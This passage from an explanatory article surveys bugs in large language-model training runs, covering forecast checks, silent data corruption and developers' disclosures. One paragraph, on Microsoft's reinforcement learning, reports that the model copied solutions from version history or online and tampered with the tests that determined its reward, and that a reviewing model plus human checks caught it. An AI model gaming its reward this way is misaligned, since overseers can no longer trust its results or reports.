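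Suppose the forecast could be off by 0.02 in either direction, so the team investigates only if the final loss is above 2.272. The next table shows what happens with bugs of three sizes. Its second column, calculated from the trend in the invented example, gives the share of the computation that a healthy run could have saved while reaching the same loss.

| Loss added by the bug | Computation wasted | Final loss if the forecast was exact | Final loss if the forecast was 0.02 too high |
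|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13% | 2.262, no alarm | 2.242, no alarm |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2.282, alarm | 2.262, no alarm |
| 0.06 | 55% | 2.312, alarm | 2.292, alarm |

A bug that wastes a third of the computation can therefore stay hidden. If the forecast was too high, a run with the smallest bug even beats it. Marin's good result is evidence against a bug with a large effect, but it doesn't rule out one whose effect was smaller than the forecast's uncertainty.

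If the smaller models have the same bug, the forecast already includes its effect on the loss. SmolLM3's full-size trials all had the seeding error, so a forecast based on them would have been too high, and the faulty run would have matched it. A team can check a forecast of the final loss only after using all the computation, so a useful forecast has to cover earlier points in the run. Marin's engineers compared the loss with a forecast about two weeks into their later run with 535 billion parameters.

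### Which checks would have caught the bugs in BLOOM, SmolLM3 and Marin

Researchers have tested an automated check on only one of the five bugs in the table below, the drifting copies in BLOOM. TrainCheck did catch an error related to SmolLM3's bug. In the error it caught, several data-loading processes shared a seed and all fetched the same data.

Marin's three mistakes are harder for these tools to catch, because the software correctly processed the wrong data or settings. Comparing the distributed run with a single-device version would not reveal the mistakes, since both would use the same poorly shuffled text and the same rotary-embedding base. Amazon's system also compares a model's configuration with the official one. That check would have caught the wrong rotary-embedding base in Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, which was supposed to use the settings of Llama 3.1 8B. To catch the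 poor shuffle and the leaked questions, a team would need simple checks of the data itself.

| Bug | Check that would catch it | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting copies (BLOOM) | TrainCheck's rule that unsplit weights are equal on all ranks | One step after the first clipped update | Tested by Jiang and colleagues on a small reproduction |
| Equal seeds (SmolLM3) | Comparison of the two halves of each split matrix | Before the first step | Inferred |
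| Weak shuffle (Marin) | List of the positions from which the first batches draw their text | Before the first step | Inferred |
| Leaked test items (Marin) | Search for test questions in the processed training data | Before the cooldown | Inferred |
| Wrong positional setting (Marin) | Comparison of the configuration with that of Llama 3.1 8B | Before the first step | Inferred from Amazon's similar check |

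## What frontier developers have disclosed about bugs in their own runs

The companies that train the largest models seldom describe their own bugs in enough detail for outsiders to tell when they occurred. OpenAI described debugging one in an April 2025 recorded discussion about training GPT-4.5. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a model with about a trillion parameters, explains several failures in the later stages of training. Stories about bugs in other well-known models circulate only as rumours.

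### A bug in a function that adds numbers

GPT-4.5's training run occasionally crashed, according to a discussion between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who worked on the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency. Lockwood, who published annotated quotations from the discussion, quotes the rate as "one every hundred steps, one every thousand steps". The speaker said the crashes were very easy to dismiss, but the team thought discipline required eliminating them.

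The team also had several other open problems whose symptoms looked unrelated. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the discussion, the correct explanation had received the fewest votes when the team guessed at the cause. The bug was in PyTorch's sum function. GPT-4.5's software mostly used specialised GPU routines and fell back on PyTorch's ready-made functions only in rare cases where speed hardly mattered. An engineer reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run reached a part of the sum function that most programs never use. Fixing the bug cleared up all the symptoms.

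The vote was reasonable because so many programs call PyTorch's sum function that somebody else would normally have found a mistake in it, whereas much of OpenAI's own code was new. But wide use of a function is evidence of correctness only for the parts that people actually use.

The published notes don't describe the faulty line, but one such mistake could cause several symptoms. Suppose the function reads one number too many when a list has an unusual length. If the extra memory location is off limits, the GPU stops with an error. If it holds a small number, the total is slightly wrong and nobody notices, and if it holds a huge one, the loss jumps. Engineers could easily open separate investigations into the crash and the jump.

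OpenAI's bug may also have produced wrong values without crashing the run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by a company that sells software for monitoring training runs, describes the result as "silent correctness failures". The evidence for this is weaker, because the quotations in the other two accounts mention only crashes and unspecified symptoms.

None of the three accounts gives the step at which the crashes began or the date of the fix, so it is unknown how much of the run the bug affected. The bug probably didn't go unnoticed for long, since a crash stops the run. Diagnosis took much longer, because the team had to choose between many possible causes. OpenAI had built monitoring to distinguish between different hardware faults, corrupted values, machine-learning bugs and races, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes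 first. By contrast, SmolLM3's seeding error was hard to notice but quick to diagnose.

Someone also asked how often a GPT-4.5 training curve looked really bad and then turned out to be fine. The speaker answered "about half the time" and added that a lower share would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough. That makes sense if missing a bug is far worse than investigating unnecessarily.

OpenAI expected to start training with bugs in its code. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker as saying that a run is very unlikely to launch without bugs, and that the team usually starts with many unresolved issues to avoid too long a delay. Some of these mainly affected speed. After the engineers resolved a few of them, the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to a length the team could accept.

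### How long a test must run to catch a rare fault

If a fault occurs independently at each step with probability p, a test of n steps misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the two rates that OpenAI mentioned.

| Length of test | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100 steps | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 61% | 95% |
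| 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| 300 steps | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 steps | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 steps | Practically zero | 5% |

A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p at each step has to test for about 3/p steps. The same rule applies after a repair. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, a run has a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without crashing even if an engineer's code change did nothing.

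Repeating a short test helps catch only some faults. Argonne National Laboratory tested its software for 50 steps after each of 46 updates, or 2,300 steps in all. A fault that occurs at random once in 1,000 steps would have only a 10% chance of escaping all 46 tests. But the tests use a fixed seed and fixed data, which produce the same batches on every run, according to Argonne's *pretraining llms* (2026). An equally rare fault that depends on the text, such as one triggered only by unusually short passages, would therefore have a 95% chance of escaping all 46 tests, the same as for a single test.

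Some faults are also more likely to appear in runs that use more chips. Suppose a fault is equally likely on every GPU and stops a run on 8,192 GPUs once in 1,000 steps. A trial on 64 GPUs with the same work per GPU would crash once in 128,000 steps, and the team would need to run it for about 384,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Small trials are a poor way to look for such faults. OpenAI ran several very large trials before GPT-4.5, which would have been much more likely to reveal them.

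### Chips that calculate wrongly without an error message

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without raising an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The usual cause is a defect that appears only under certain conditions, such as high temperature or heavy load, or after long use.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two large developers. Meta attributed six of the 419 failures mentioned earlier, from 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, to silent data corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both figures leave out any corruption that nobody recognised.

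To measure the effect on training, the researchers obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. Some had passed the same tests earlier and failed only after use in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of every calculation, which made healthy machines give exactly the same results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

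In some experiments, the researchers repeatedly overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's, to stop errors from building up.

| Comparison | Values overwritten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each attention and feed-forward block | After every block | Errors on 12 of the 15 machines, in at most 2.9% of values on average |
| Gradient at each step | After every step | Error never above 5.1% of the gradient's norm |
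| Pretraining from scratch | Never | Same loss curves, but weights that drifted apart |
| Further training on six sets of questions | Never | Mostly normal scores, but one model that scored zero |

No one would have noticed the errors from the loss curves during pretraining. One machine calculated correctly for 450 steps, and then its model's weights quickly began to drift from the healthy model's. The weights drifted at a similar rate on most machines, although the share of wrong values differed by a factor of millions. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly starts the drift, and ordinary training then enlarges it.

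This drift does not necessarily make a model worse. After further training on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the healthy model answered 90.8% correctly. A second healthy model, trained with a different random seed, disagreed with the first on 6.7% of the answers, and nearly all the models from faulty machines disagreed with the first on fewer. The exception was a model whose loss spiked near the end of training, which left it no time to recover, and it answered none of the questions correctly. On other machines, the loss spiked earlier and the models recovered.

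The researchers also tried a standard checksum for matrix multiplication. If C = AB, adding up each row of C should give the same result as adding up each row of B and then multiplying by A. For example:

| Calculation | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C = AB | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Row sums of C | 41 | 93 |
| A times the row sums of B (11 and 15) | 41 | 93 |

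If a faulty chip computes 23 instead of 22, the first row of C adds up to 42, and the mismatch reveals the error.

Real calculations involve rounding, so the test must allow small differences. Its tolerance is k·u times the sizes of the two matrices, where k is the number of products added for each entry and u is the relative rounding error. With k = 4,096, k·u is about 0.0002 in FP32 but 16 in BF16. A tolerance that large would hide almost any error, so the researchers ran the test in FP32. It raised frequent alarms on only one of the faulty machines and few or none on the others.

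They suggest repeating part of the calculation instead. At each step, a spare group of chips would process the same text as one of the working groups and compare the gradients, much as Google used spare machines to look for corruption during Gemini's training. This adds little computation to a large run, but it also checks only a small share of the work. With 100 working groups, the spare group would check each one once every 100 steps. If a faulty group makes an error in one step out of 100, the team would need about 10,000 steps on average to catch the fault.

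These experiments probably exaggerate the typical effect on a large run, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. If 100 groups average their gradients, a 5% error in one of them shrinks to about 0.05%. Averaging gives less protection against a rare, enormous error. The study's pretraining runs were also short and never had a loss spike, so they don't show how often corruption causes loss spikes in runs that last several months.

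### Telling a faulty chip from a code bug

To tell a faulty chip from a code bug, engineers can rerun the same steps from a checkpoint just before the problem appeared, first on the same machines and then on others.

| Result of repeating the steps | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| Same fault on every set of machines | Code, settings or text |
| Fault only when one particular machine takes part | That machine |
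| Different results on the same machines | A race in the code or an intermittent hardware fault |

The method works only if a healthy system gives exactly the same result every time. Microsoft AI accepted slower training to achieve this. Its engineers kept the order of the text and of the additions constant, and they saved the state of the random-number generators in every checkpoint. They also turned off a network feature that speeds up the exchange of gradients but can add them in a different order each time.

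Because Microsoft's run can be repeated exactly, its engineers have an additional check after crashes. When the run restarts from a checkpoint, they compare the losses from the repeated steps with the original ones. A difference means that the hardware or software behaved differently the second time. But the run spent only 6.5 hours repeating steps, a little over 1% of its duration, so this check covers little of the training. It also can't catch a bug that behaves the same way each time, like BLOOM's clipping error or SmolLM3's equal seeds.

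Investigating a hardware fault can make it disappear. During the block-by-block comparison, the machines spent more time waiting and were under less load, and one of them hardly ever made an error. When the researchers compared only the gradients, the same machine made errors at every step. An engineer who adds checks to find such a fault may see it disappear and wrongly conclude that a recent code change fixed it. Extra checks can also hide race conditions, because they change the timing, as BLOOM's workaround for its freezes did.

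### What Microsoft reported about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 GPUs. At 134 million tokens per batch, the run took about 224,000 steps. The loss spiked several times early on but recovered quickly, and the engineers skipped no batches and changed no settings during the run. The model divides its work among groups of weights called experts. The spikes mostly affected computer code and coincided with too many tokens going to a few experts.

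Microsoft AI reports that 90% of the run's time was productive and 51 hours were lost, which implies a total of about 510 hours, or three weeks. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when training continued at reduced speed, which the engineers treated as incidents even if nothing had crashed. By comparison, little more than half of OPT-175B's training time may have been productive.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, caused more trouble. One program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. The two use different code, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. If one program's probability is 0.01% higher for every token, its probability for a 10,000-token answer is 2.7 times as high. Such a gap grows with the length of the answer, and Microsoft's model could write up to 128,000 tokens.

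In early runs, these small discrepancies sometimes built up until training collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint often didn't help, because the weights had become unstable many steps before the collapse. To keep the progress, Microsoft's engineers collected about a million of the model's successful solutions, trained an earlier version of the model on them and continued from there. Later they used the same number format in both programs and made the updating program reuse the generating program's choice of experts. The discrepancies are a numerical instability rather than a bug in the sense used here.

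A related mismatch looks more like a human mistake. When generating an answer, the first program considered only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 97% of the total probability, and scaled their probabilities up to sum to 100%. If the second program still counted all tokens, its probabilities were up to 3% lower. Over 100 tokens, the difference could compound to a factor of 21. Microsoft found that this could make training diverge within a few steps, so the problem was hard to miss. The engineers fixed it by excluding the same tokens from both calculations.

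Some of the programming tasks also contained their own solutions. Microsoft built the tasks from real changes to public software, and a project's version history could include the later change that solved the problem. The model sometimes searched the history for that change or looked for it online. In other cases, it tampered with the tests that determined its reward. A language model reviewed the attempts, and people checked the ones it flagged. The engineers then removed the later history, restricted internet access and restored altered test files before grading.

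This is similar to Marin's leaked test questions, except that copying a solution raises the reward. The leak would have made the average reward curve look better, so the team had to inspect what the model was doing to find the problem. Microsoft does not say what share of tasks was affected or how long the model trained on them.

### Unconfirmed stories about GPT-4, Llama 4 and Gemini 2 Pro

In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats stories about three models after a conversation with someone he does not name. He calls one story a rumour and introduces the other two with "apparently". All three are hearsay, but the mechanisms they describe are plausible enough to be worth understanding.

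GPT-4's training is said to have been slow at first because the software added numbers from different ranks in FP16. Neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 apart just above that. If a program adds 10,000 ones to a running total, the total stops at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct sum, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. Dwarkesh Patel's example mistakenly has the total stopping at 1,024, but that error isn't evidence for or against the story.

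The order of the additions determines whether such an error matters. If the program instead adds 8,192 ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 8,192. The OPT-175B team also exchanged gradients in FP16 and reported no error of this kind.

Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts model, allegedly assigned tokens to its experts by having each expert take the tokens that scored highest for it. Suppose an expert can take two of the four tokens in a passage, and the first two score 0.7 and 0.6. It takes them if the last two score 0.2 and 0.1, but takes the last two if they score 0.9 and 0.8. The treatment of the first two tokens therefore depends on later text, which can give the model hints about the tokens it is supposed to predict. The finished model doesn't get these hints when it writes a text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

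Gemini 2 Pro allegedly had a similar leak because its experts dropped some tokens when they received too many, so a later token could displace an earlier one. Microsoft AI also warns that dropping tokens can leak information from later text, and switched to a method that drops none. Its warning supports the claim that dropping tokens can cause such a leak, but isn't evidence that this happened in Google's model.

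A leak of this kind would probably lower the training loss, so an engineer watching for unusually high values would miss it. An engineer could detect it before training by changing the last token of a passage and checking whether the model's outputs for the earlier tokens change. Even if the Llama 4 story is true, the leak may not have been a bug, because Meta's engineers could have known about it and accepted it in return for an even distribution of work.

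### Whether scale makes bugs easier or harder to find

Large developers can put far more people on a problem. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5, which one speaker said took almost all of OpenAI's effort at the time, and planning began about a year before the run. Marin and SmolLM3 had nothing comparable. Large developers also learn from earlier runs. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people.

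Trial runs are another advantage. Microsoft tests changes on a series of models from 365 million to 36 billion active parameters, and it adopts a change only if the benefit holds up as the models grow. It also uses data from these trials to forecast loss. Both developers measure progress on their own private code, which helps protect against leaked test questions because outsiders have never seen it.

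Trial runs can have the same bugs as the final run, as SmolLM3's did. The person who spoke to Dwarkesh Patel stressed the risk of combining many improvements, each of which might introduce a small bias.

New code is the strongest reason to expect more bugs at the frontier. OpenAI could not train GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4, partly because no single cluster was big enough and it had to spread the work over several. The hardware was also new, and failures were much more frequent early in the run. Microsoft wrote its training software from scratch and made more than 20 changes for speed while developing the base model. Smaller teams can often use hardware and software that others have already tested, although DeepSpeed's new optimizer is an exception.

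Adding ranks makes a rare crash more frequent, so the team is more likely to see it and can test a fix sooner. But it also makes a silent error on one rank harder to see, because the average includes more healthy ranks.

Tests at full size also take a lot of compute. One day of Microsoft's run took nearly 200,000 GPU-hours, almost as many as SmolLM3's entire final run, and Microsoft's GPUs were faster. A team is unlikely to repeat several days of such a run just to find out which of two changes removed a symptom.

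Developers usually have no run of equal size to compare with their largest run, but they can have a close substitute. Before training its new model, which has 35 billion active parameters, Microsoft had trained one with 23 billion on the same number of tokens. On a private collection of code, the older model scored 0.2483 bits per byte and the new one 0.2441, an improvement of 1.7%. This comparison is much closer than SmolLM3's with a smaller model, but the new model would still have beaten the old one if a bug had made its score 1% worse.

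The people involved disagree more about whether new problems will eventually stop appearing than about these points. If training runs fail in only a handful of ways, a developer that has fixed them all can expect smooth runs. Dwarkesh Patel's source thinks new faults will keep appearing at each scale, because numerical errors alone can take so many forms. GPT-4.5's bug fits that view, since the sum function was one of the most familiar parts of the software and still failed when a new run used it in an unusual way.
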